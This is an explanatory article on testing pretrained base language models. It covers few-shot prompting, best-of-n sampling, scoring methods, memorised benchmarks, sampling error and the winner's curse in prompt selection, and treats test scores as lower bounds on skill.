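# Few-shot prompting and best-of-n sampling as lower bounds on base model skill

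## Base models and the ways of testing them

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents. Its developers have not yet trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Few-shot prompting and best-of-n sampling are two ways of testing what such a model can do without changing it. In few-shot prompting, a tester puts a few solved examples before the question. In best-of-n sampling, the tester draws n answers and keeps the one that a selector, such as a set of unit tests, ranks highest. Researchers call such methods elicitation, and they often read the resulting score as a lower bound, meaning that the model has at least this much skill and perhaps more that the test did not bring out.

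The best-known early case is OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on more than two dozen datasets without any fine-tuning. By October 2026, Qin, Huang and colleagues were running base models as agents that repair real software (*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*).

### How a base model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model outputs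 an end marker or the program reaches a length limit.

Pretraining shapes these probabilities. At each position in a document, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to reduce this penalty.

Nothing in this objective rewards answering a question. Suppose the whole prompt is "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" One plausible continuation is "Ethanol boils at about 78 °C, some 22 degrees below water." Another is "What is the boiling point of methanol? Which of the two evaporates faster from an open dish, and why?" The first would fit a reference page and the second a chemistry worksheet. The web has plenty of both, and the prompt doesn't show which one it comes from. A model could give the right figure on one run and continue the worksheet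 on the next, and a grader would mark the second run wrong.

Base models can respond to a request with another request instead of fulfilling it. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* reproduces a case from early work with GPT models, in which a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old drew a request to explain the theory of gravity to one. Course slides from Waterloo NLP trace such failures to lists of questions in the training data, such as homework assignments. The Berkeley CS 288 (2026) slides address the problem by formatting the prompt as a web document. For a Chinese translation, the prompt lists several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its translation, with the last translation left blank.

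### Temperature

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so the answers vary from run to run.

Temperature is a setting that moves between these behaviours. The network's raw output for each token is a score u, the logit. The program divides every logit by the temperature τ and then converts the results into probabilities:

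P(token) = exp(u/τ) / (sum of exp(u′/τ) over all tokens u′ in the vocabulary)

The textbook example has logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which give these probabilities:

| Next token | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures approach greedy decoding, and higher ones flatten the distribution towards a uniform draw. The setting affects what a score means. A greedy run records one success or failure per question. Samples at temperature 1 estimate the model's expected performance, and *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) uses them for this purpose. Because samples vary, pass@k, the chance that at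 least one of k answers is correct, can exceed the score of a single attempt.

### Prompting and training

Brown and colleagues set the standard terms for prompts. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction in ordinary language and no solved examples. A one-shot prompt adds one example, or demonstration. A few-shot prompt contains several, and for GPT-3 that typically meant 10 to 100, as many as would fit in its context window of 2,048 tokens. Recent tests often use fewer. Qian and colleagues, for example, compared zero with five. In all these settings the model's weights do not change, and the demonstrations are part of the text that the model continues. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may need an example to know what format the tester wants. They gave the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre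 dash, which does not specify what the table should contain.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model to predict the next token, but on a collection of instructions paired with good responses. After enough of these pairs, an answer becomes the likely continuation of a question. The collections are tiny compared with the pretraining data. Developers usually follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The reward can come from a second model trained on people's preferences between answers.

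Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces that second model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, uses a program to compare the final answer with a key or test whether the response obeys a stated constraint. A correct response earns a fixed reward and any other response earns zero. The method therefore works much better for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, than for essay writing. A post-trained model is one that has gone through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.

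### Two ways of scoring

Testers can score a base model without letting it write anything. In likelihood scoring they supply the candidate answers and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Jurafsky and Martin use the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and ask whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. When an answer runs over several tokens, the tester adds up their logarithms:

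score = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

Every extra token lowers this sum, so the raw score favours short answers. An answer of three tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of 0.125 and scores lower than a one-token answer with probability 0.2. Testers correct for this by dividing the score by the number of tokens or characters. To correct for phrases that are common whatever the question, Brown and colleagues divided each answer's probability by its probability after "Answer:" with no question in front, for three of their datasets.

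The layout of the question matters too. In the cloze form, the prompt contains only the question, and the model scores the full text of each option without seeing the others. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt lists all the options under letters, and the model scores only the letters. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) note in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such tests, that smaller base models need the cloze form, while larger ones can use the multiple-choice form. Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared pairs of test set-ups that differed in only one design choice. They judged each set-up by how steadily its scores rose during training, how far the scores stood above chance and how consistently they ranked models. For models with 2 billion parameters (weights), the cloze form won 76% of its comparisons and the multiple-choice form won 20%. For three models with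 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Three models is a small sample, and the team calls the difference suggestive.

In generation scoring, the model writes an answer, and a program extracts the result and compares it with an answer key, or runs it if it is code. This is closer to how people use models, and it is harder for a base model, which has to write the answer in a form the program can find and then stop. A model that writes the right number and then starts a second problem may be marked wrong, depending on how the program extracts the answer.

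Likelihood scoring and generation scoring can rank models differently. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-7B scored slightly higher than Qwen-2.5-3B under likelihood scoring but lower under generation scoring. Rankings can also change with the details of likelihood scoring. Qian and colleagues used it to rank six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data, under two set-ups. Both set-ups used five demonstrations and took the best result over several prompts, but they differed in layout, length correction, metric and averaging. The two rankings were largely the reverse of each other, and the model trained on the MADLAD-400 web collection came first in one and last in the other.

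### The benchmarks

Several sets of test questions recur in research on base models. SuperGLUE is a suite of English language-understanding tasks, such as answering questions about a passage or judging whether one sentence follows from another. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic and have numerical answers. MATH draws its problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The AIME is an American competition exam run by the MAA, which describes it as 15 questions in three hours, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. This format makes answers easy to grade and unlikely to be guessed by luck.

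SWE-bench Verified contains 500 reported bugs from public Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the project's code, and has to edit the code to fix the bug. An edit counts only if it passes tests that the model never sees (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Some of these tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that the edit hasn't broken anything else.

OpenAI has since stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed. Many of these flaws were tests that reject correct solutions, which lowers scores. Every leading model that the company probed could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details from memory, which raises scores. Memorisation is a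 problem for base models too, since their pretraining data can include the same public code.

### Why test a model before fine-tuning

Hardly anyone uses a base model as a product. Developers test base models mainly to choose between pretraining runs. In a typical case, a team trains a small model on each candidate training dataset and keeps the dataset whose model scores best. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares finished base models of roughly similar size, whose GSM8K scores range from 30.0 to 84.5.

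Fine-tuning every candidate first takes extra compute and, as Qin and colleagues point out, changes the model under evaluation, though it may seem the more direct test. Multiple-choice knowledge tests avoid both problems, but Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found that base models' scores on them correlated only weakly with how well the same models answered open-ended medical questions after instruction tuning. They then built pairs of responses, one meeting a list of criteria and the other breaking some of them, and measured how often each base model gave the better response the higher probability. On a benchmark of complex instructions, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 with the scores of the instruction-tuned versions, which suggests that a base model can favour good answers before it can reliably write them.

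Researchers test base models for a different reason, to learn what later training adds. A post-trained model's score reflects both pretraining and what came afterwards, and only measuring the base model can separate the two. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI described its fine-tuning of GPT-3 as a process that "unlocks" abilities the model already had. It reasoned that a stage using less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining could teach little that was new. This argument rests on the amount of compute and data used, so it needs testing on the models themselves. Comparing base and post-trained models can also show what later training takes away. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares how much probability base models and their post-trained versions assign to the responses that people gave in experiments.

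Safety evaluators care about base models because developers release some models with open weights, which anyone can download. Others can then fine-tune these models in ways the developer never tried, so evaluators cannot judge what a model may do later from its behaviour on release day alone. In its 2024 account of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's score on an easier version of the benchmark ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software that outside developers had built around it, and concluded that risk assessments must allow for such outside improvements. GPT-4's weights were never public, but outsiders can change an open-weight model's weights as well as the surrounding software, so its evaluators must allow for a wider range of changes.

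The value of a base model's score depends on how much the score varies with the prompt and how large the gap to fine-tuning is. A score that changes with the layout of the question partly measures the tester's choices. Published comparisons of base and post-trained models differ widely on the size of the gap. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, human graders gave the base version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 2.7% and the post-trained version 40.5%, although the prompts and output limits also differed. *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 pairs of base and post-trained models on the same 21 language tasks with few-shot prompts. No pair differed by more than 4 points on average, and the base model was ahead in half of the pairs.

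## When a test score is a lower bound on skill

A score can be a lower bound on skill only if skill has a definition of its own. The definition that fits is the highest expected score that any procedure could get from the model without changing its weights. A procedure covers everything the tester controls: the prompt, the temperature, the number of samples, the selector and the program that extracts the answer. If s(e) is the average score that procedure e would reach over an unlimited supply of new questions of the same kind, then

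skill = the maximum of s(e) over all procedures e that leave the weights unchanged

If a model's skill is the highest average score that any procedure can get from it, then a single procedure either matches that skill or understates it. Suppose three prompts would average 41%, 55% and 62%. The skill is then at least 62%, and a fourth prompt might show that it is higher. Nobody can try every prompt, so this kind of testing never gives an upper bound.

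The set of allowed procedures needs a limit, because any model able to copy would get full marks if the prompt contained the answers. Worked solutions to other questions are acceptable. A textbook chapter pasted before the question is harder to judge, since the score then depends partly on how well the model uses the chapter. A tester who allows such prompts is measuring a different skill and should say so.

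Researchers have also defined capability in other ways. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires a model's average performance over a range of prompts to stay above a baseline and to hold up under small rewordings. A model that scores 90% on four-choice questions with one wording and 25%, the chance rate, with nine others has a maximum score of 90% but an average of 31.5%. The average better predicts what an ordinary user will get, while the maximum better predicts what a determined user could get. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This definition is closer to the maximum, since a failure under a bad prompt need not count against the model, but it also requires reliability, which an average score doesn't capture.

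### Gwern's maxim

The pseudonymous writer Gwern tweeted on 17 July 2020: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." OpenAI had recently given outsiders access to GPT-3, and some of them were presenting its mistakes as evidence of what it could not do. Gwern wrote that when GPT-3 "failed", "the failure was mine", because a different prompt or different sampling settings had nearly always worked in the end.

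A test score is a lower bound on skill, so a model that scores low under one procedure may still score higher under another. Repeated failure under varied and competent prompting is evidence that the model lacks the skill, though it is never proof. Requiring proof would make claims of hidden skill impossible to refute.

Writers on AI governance have adopted the same reasoning. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's own capability evaluation as a lower bound and recommends that developers publish it as one, along with the test conditions. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the behaviour is really a claim about a testing configuration.

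A test score is a lower bound on a model's skill only if the answers come from the model and neither guessing nor memorised questions explain the score. The tester also has to allow for sampling error, and must not pick the best prompt using the same questions that produce the reported score.

### Answers that come from the prompt or the selector

A prompt can bias a model towards an answer regardless of the subject in the query. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) measured this on LAMA, a test in which a model completes factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was". The researchers found the answer that each prompt favoured most, such as "Christian", and gave it to every query. With BERT-base, an older model that fills in blanks, this earned a non-trivial score on LAMA. It earned much less on WIKI-UNI, a test whose correct answers are evenly distributed. Part of a LAMA score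 can therefore come from a match between the prompt's bias and the most common answers.

Selectors can add information too. If a model guesses at random on a four-choice question and the tester draws 16 answers, at least one will be correct 99% of the time, and a selector that uses the answer key will find it. The result then reflects the key and the number of attempts rather than any knowledge in the model. Testers can check for this by asking whether the selector would still work on a question whose answer nobody knows yet. A majority vote would, as would unit tests that a programmer wrote before seeing any solution, but an answer key would not.

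### Guessing

A test score shows skill only if it is higher than a model could get by guessing. Random guessing gets about 25% with one attempt at each four-choice question, but a model that always picks "B" scores 40% if 40% of the correct answers are "B".

A score above the floor still contains some lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. With a guess floor g, its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)g, so

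k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 65% on four-choice questions corresponds to knowing about 53% of the answers. This is a simplification, because a model can also rule out one or two options and guess among the others, but it shows why "the model scores at least 65%" and "the model knows at least 65% of the answers" are different claims.

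Questions with open numerical answers have a much lower floor, but it isn't zero. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the opening part of problems from the 2025 AIME. The base model Llama 3.1-8B reached the correct answer to one of the 30 problems through faulty reasoning. This added 3.3 percentage points to its score because the grader checked only the final number.

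### Memorised questions

A test score describes a skill only if the test questions are representative of new questions of the same kind. A model that saw a question and its answer in pretraining may reproduce the answer but be unable to solve a similar question with different numbers. Its score is then accurate for the test but is not a lower bound on any skill beyond it.

Wu and colleagues looked for this in the Qwen2.5 models, which do unusually well on mathematics benchmarks. They cut each problem short, let the model continue the text by greedy decoding, and counted how often it wrote the missing part word for word. They also counted how often the continuation contained the correct answer. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and LiveMathBench is a collection whose May 2025 version came out after the Qwen2.5 models. With the first 60% of each problem as the prompt,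 the results were:

| Model and test | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Even when given only 40% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems. Some endings are predictable, so it helps to compare completion rates on old and new tests. Given 80% of each problem, Llama 3.1-8B completed 10% of the 2025 AIME problems exactly, although the team found no sign that it had memorised them. Predictable endings can't explain a completion rate above 50% on MATH-500 and zero on LiveMathBench.

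Despite this finding, Qwen2.5 has some mathematical skill. Wu and colleagues also generated arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. The Qwen2.5 models solved many of the short ones, and their accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. A tester who wants a lower bound on arithmetic or algebra skill can use scores on new problems like these. The MATH-500 score mixes skill with recall in a way that nobody can separate from the score alone.

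### Sampling error

A test uses a limited number of questions, so the observed score can exceed the expected score by luck. Suppose a model answers 130 of 200 questions correctly, or 65%. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the luck, is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.034

For a lower bound with 95% confidence, the tester subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the measured score, which gives 0.65 − 0.055, or about 59%. This rule overstates the expected score in roughly one test out of 20. The tester can therefore claim "at least 59%". Using the measured score itself as the bound, "at least 65%" in this case, would be wrong about half the time.

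On a small test, the lower bound falls much further below the score. A model that solves 10 of the 30 problems in one year's pair of AIME exams scores 33%, but the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about 19%. The calculation also assumes that the questions are drawn independently from the kind the tester cares about. Near-copies break the independence assumption, since ten versions of one problem provide little more information than one.

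### Choosing the best prompt on the test questions

A model's skill is the best performance it can reach with any procedure, so trying many prompts and keeping the best one is a reasonable way to search for it. But if the tester uses the same questions to choose the prompt and to report its score, the winning prompt is likely to be one that was lucky on those questions, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

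Suppose a model has no skill at all at a four-choice test and guesses independently under each prompt. The expected score is 25% for every prompt, and on 200 questions the standard error is 3.1 points. The best of 50 such scores lies on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, at roughly 32%. The expected best score depends on the number of prompts and the number of questions:

| Prompts tried | Best score, 200 questions | Best score, 1,000 questions |
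|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 28.6% | 26.6% |
| 10 | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| 50 | 31.9% | 28.1% |
| 200 | 33.4% | 28.8% |

Subtracting the ordinary sampling error does not fix this. For a score of 32% on 200 questions, the rule from the previous example gives a lower bound of 26.6%, which is still above chance. The rule allows for luck in one test, but this tester has run 50. A stricter rule divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of prompts, which means subtracting about 3.1 standard errors and lowers the bound to 22%. It is simpler to score the winning prompt once on new questions, where the guessing model's expected score returns to 25%.

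Real prompts are less independent than these guesses, since a model tends to fail the same hard questions under all of them, and this makes the inflation smaller. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured an inflation of 1.5 points when a team reported the best of three candidates on the data used to choose it, and 4.0 points with 50 candidates. It grew roughly in line with

σ√(2 log H) / √M

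where H is the number of candidates, M the number of questions and σ the standard deviation of the score on a single question. The formula is approximate. For the 50 guessing prompts it gives 8.6 points, against about 7 in the direct calculation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested the same idea on programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the best version. The researchers held back 600 questions per task to measure the true gain. Across selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the share of the measured gain that was real matched what a model of random noise implied.

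Published scores may already reflect the choice of a favourable prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) re-ran embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with many plausible instructions. Most of the scores reported by developers were above the study's median. The researchers call selectively reporting a favourable prompt "prompt hacking" and note that it need not be deliberate. If skill is defined as a maximum, developers are entitled to use a prompt that really is better. Only the part of the score that is due to luck is a problem, and comparing the score with the median can't show how large that part is.

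Choosing the prompt on separate labelled questions avoids the bias, but the score can then overstate how well the model learns from few examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that earlier work had greatly overestimated this ability, because researchers tuned their prompts on many labelled examples beyond the few in the prompt. GPT-3's developers, for instance, had tried different phrasings and numbers of demonstrations to improve its accuracy on validation data.

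Perez and colleagues tested how well someone could choose a prompt using only the few solved examples included with it. They used 41 kinds of fact from LAMA, an average of 12 prompts for each, and nine models from 82 million to 175 billion parameters. Each prompt came with five examples. One selection method measured the probability the model assigned to each example's answer, given the other four. Another did the same using only the examples that came before it. The prompts chosen by these methods scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, and closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For the largest GPT-3 model, the first method picked the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. The team also tried up to 40 examples on the smaller models and found no consistent improvement.

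The team chose the best prompt by its accuracy on the held-out questions, about 120 for each kind of fact, so some of the 5 to 7 point gap may be the winner's curse again. The rest is a real difference between prompts. The lower figure is realistic for a person with five examples and no other data, but the higher one, once corrected for luck, is still a valid lower bound on what the weights contain. This is because choosing one of 16 prompts gives the model at most four bits of information from the labelled data (2⁴ = 16), far too little to teach it hundreds of facts.

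Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers report every prompt they considered and how they chose among them. They also recommend counting all the labelled examples that influenced any decision and, if possible, running the final test only once. With these details, a reader can work out which kind of claim a score supports.

### The "yo be real" test

In July 2020 a small experiment with GPT-3 became a popular argument that the model had more skill than its failures suggested. Kevin Lacker had found that GPT-3 answered ordinary factual questions well but also answered absurd ones, saying for example that the sun has one eye. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then added an introduction to the prompt, describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. With this introduction, GPT-3 began to reject the absurd questions.

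Arram Sabeti tested the idea more widely in a GPT-3 post on arr.am, with a longer prompt and the temperature at zero. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. A model that ignored the content would reject both kinds equally often, so GPT-3 did much better than chance. Most of the errors were on questions that make sense but have no knowable answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

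The test is weaker on the other premises. When GPT-3 rejected a question about how a hard drive works, Sabeti noticed that both "How" questions among the prompt's examples were nonsense. He added two sensible ones, asked about the hard drive again and counted the new answer as a success. This is a minor case of tuning the prompt on the test, and without it the count is 28 of 36. A more serious problem is that GPT-3 rejected six of eight sensible questions he made by changing words in the nonsense examples. For instance, it rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?", which he had adapted from "Where do rocks learn to play piano?" The tally of 36 leaves out these eight questions. They show that some of GPT-3's apparent judgement came from how closely a question resembled the examples.

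The argument resumed in June 2022, when the LessWrong user rictic posted *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply to an article by Douglas Hofstadter in *The Economist*. The post used a shorter version of the prompt. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones, and wrote questions to test this. Davis also added three examples and a third permitted reply, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that the model couldn't answer.

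GPT-3 still rejected some meaningful questions, such as whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. Davis concluded that it did better than chance at telling the categories apart but was "certainly not reliable". Davis used a small sample and chose questions likely to cause trouble, so the error rate is weak evidence about ordinary questions. Davis did not name the version of GPT-3. Commenters on the LessWrong post used text-davinci-002, a post-trained model, so their results are not direct evidence about the base model of 2020.

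One of those commenters found that the model rejected a question about the size of the house where the writer Lysander Spooner grew up. Gwern reran the questions, drawing 20 answers for each and keeping the one the model rated most probable. This time the model replied that there was no record of the house's size. Better sampling removed this failure, which supports Gwern's maxim, but it did not remove every failure. In the new run, the model dismissed a question about whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla as nonsense, though it had answered that question correctly for the commenter.

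Another objection in the comment thread of *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* is that the prompt makes the task easier by announcing that some questions will be nonsense. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model that predicts text should start with a very low probability that a question is nonsense. As an illustration, the commenter suggested 1 in 10,000 without the announcement and 1 in 3 with it. For the model to reach 80% from 1 in 3, the question's wording has to be 8 times as likely if the question is nonsense as if it makes sense, compared with about 40,000 times as likely when starting from 1 in 10,000. Crude clues, such as words from unrelated subjects in one sentence, might be enough for the easier task.

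Sabeti's result therefore supports the claim that GPT-3 could tell obvious nonsense from common questions far better than chance when the prompt warned of nonsense. This claim is narrower than the popular one. Davis's counterexamples do not refute it, because they are failures on unusual questions, but they are evidence against extending it to meaningful questions in general. Neither experiment shows that GPT-3 would notice nonsense without a warning, and Lacker's original test is evidence that it often didn't.

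### Reliable success, occasional success and fine-tuning

The word "can" is also ambiguous. A model that "can" solve a problem might solve it nearly every time, once in 50 attempts, or only after further training. A score that is a lower bound on one of these abilities need not be a lower bound on the others.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates reliable from occasional success with two thresholds on the probability that a single attempt at a question is correct. Success is practically impossible below a tiny value ε and reliable above a higher value δ. The model sometimes gets questions between the two thresholds right, but one correct answer to such a question may be a lucky guess.

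A model's score can differ greatly between one attempt and many. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, the expected score on a single attempt is 5%, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 50 independent attempts, called pass@50, is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Pass@50 describes what the model produces occasionally, and it puts only a weak lower bound on single-attempt success. Since pass@k cannot exceed k times the single-attempt success rate, a pass@50 of 92% guarantees only that this rate is at least 1.8%. To turn occasional success into a usable score, the tester needs a selector that can recognise the correct answer without the answer key.

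The definition of skill excludes performance after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights. A skill found by prompting isn't guaranteed to survive training, though developers often assume it will survive and probably improve. Their assumption is reasonable when the training is competent and aims at the same task. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards on arithmetic problems they had generated, its performance rose steadily. When they inverted the rewards, so that wrong answers received higher rewards, its performance collapsed. Training aimed at something else can also reduce a model's skill, as in the pairs where İrsoy and colleagues found that the base model did better.

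If someone can choose any amount of training, including none, the best result they can get is at least as good as the prompted score, because they can leave the model as it is. This is the bound that matters for open-weight models, whose users can keep the original weights. It does not guarantee that any particular fine-tuned model will match the prompted score. The prompted score is also not an upper bound, because training can teach a model things that no prompt would have brought out. Some researchers treat the base model's pass@k at large k as an upper limit on what RLVR can achieve, but that is an empirical claim about one kind of training and does not follow from the definition of skill.

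## What examples in the prompt do

A few-shot score measures the base model alone only if the demonstrations taught the model nothing. Demonstrations can raise a score by showing the model which of its existing skills the tester wants, or by teaching it a task it could not do before. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls these task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies the task from what the inputs and labels look like, so it would do as well if the tester had paired them at random. In task learning, it infers from the pairs which label goes with which input. A model that has read many film reviews can recognise a sentiment test from a few reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". If the labels are arbitrary symbols, it has to work out from the pairs what each one stands for.

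### GPT-3's few-shot results

For each test question, Brown and colleagues drew K examples, usually 10 to 100, at random from the task's training set. More examples usually helped but not always, so where a task had a separate development set, meaning labelled questions kept for tuning, they used it to choose K. The largest GPT-3 model scored as follows, in per cent:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
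|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Restoring words with cycled letters | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Removing symbols inserted in words | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring words spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

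The TriviaQA result suggests recognition. Solved questions about other facts can't supply the answer to a new one, and GPT-3 reached nine tenths of its few-shot score with no examples. The cycled-letter task, in which the model receives "lyinevitab" and should write "inevitably", looks more like learning. GPT-3 could hardly do it without examples, but with 100 it restored more than a third of the words. Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", because such artificial puzzles are unlikely to occur in the training data, though they could not confirm this. They placed tasks on a spectrum from translation, which the model must have learned in pretraining, to unscrambling, which it probably learned from the prompt.

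With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of three-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. GPT-3's developers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, and many of the model's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1. GPT-3 was therefore probably calculating answers rather than recalling them, but this doesn't show where it learned to calculate.

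A large jump from zero-shot to few-shot accuracy is weak evidence that the model learned the skill from the examples. GPT-3's score on WebQuestions nearly tripled, although the benchmark tests factual knowledge, as TriviaQA does. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions or the style of the answers were unusual for GPT-3. If so, the examples taught the model a style rather than facts. Skianis and Likas (2026) provide a clearer case in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. Given a country in a bare "Input, Output" layout with no instruction, the small base model Qwen2.5-0.5B named the capital 1.9% of the time, mostly because it copied the input. With 16 solved pairs in the prompt, it reached 97.0% on other countries. The pairs didn't include those countries' capitals, so the model must have known them already.

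GPT-3's cycled-letter score may be partly a result of the same kind. The first example accounts for about half of the rise, and a single example shows what the task is but gives little practice at it. The other 99 examples added 16 points, which fits learning better. On words spelled backwards, 100 examples did not help, so anything GPT-3 learned from prompts was limited.

### Evidence for recognition

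Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that examples mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned. They tested French-to-English translation on two smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. On Curie, a prompt with only the French phrase and the labels "French:" and "English:" scored 33.3, while ten examples in OpenAI's original format scored 27.9. Adding one example to the simpler prompt lowered its score to 27.6, because the model tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story. Adding ten examples gave 33.4, almost the same as with none.

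On Babbage, the simple prompt scored slightly below OpenAI's ten-example format, 23.5 against 25.1, but a prompt describing a "masterful French translator" scored 26.5. The experiment covers only one task, and ten sentences are too few to teach French, so any examples were likely to help by letting the model recognize the task. The experiment also does not rule out a benefit from longer prompts. OpenAI had reported scores of 36.4 and 38.3 with 64 examples, on models that Reynolds and McDonell took to be the same two, but they could not repeat that test because their access was limited.

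*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether demonstrations need correct labels. The study used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, all but one of which were base models. Prompts had 16 demonstrations, with either correct labels or labels drawn at random from the permitted ones. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Scores also rose little beyond eight demonstrations, whereas ordinary supervised training benefits a lot from extra data at that stage.

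Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. For most of the models tested, replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under ordinary scoring, in which the model predicts the label from the input. Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels were about as bad as none, or worse. On these tasks, the examples mainly showed the model what kind of text to expect, which answers were permitted and what format to follow. Min and colleagues add that this counts as learning only if the term is broad enough to include adapting to a format.

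The averages understate how much the labels matter. Several of the smaller models barely beat guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much. On a set of financial news sentences, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J lost nearly 14 points when the labels were random.

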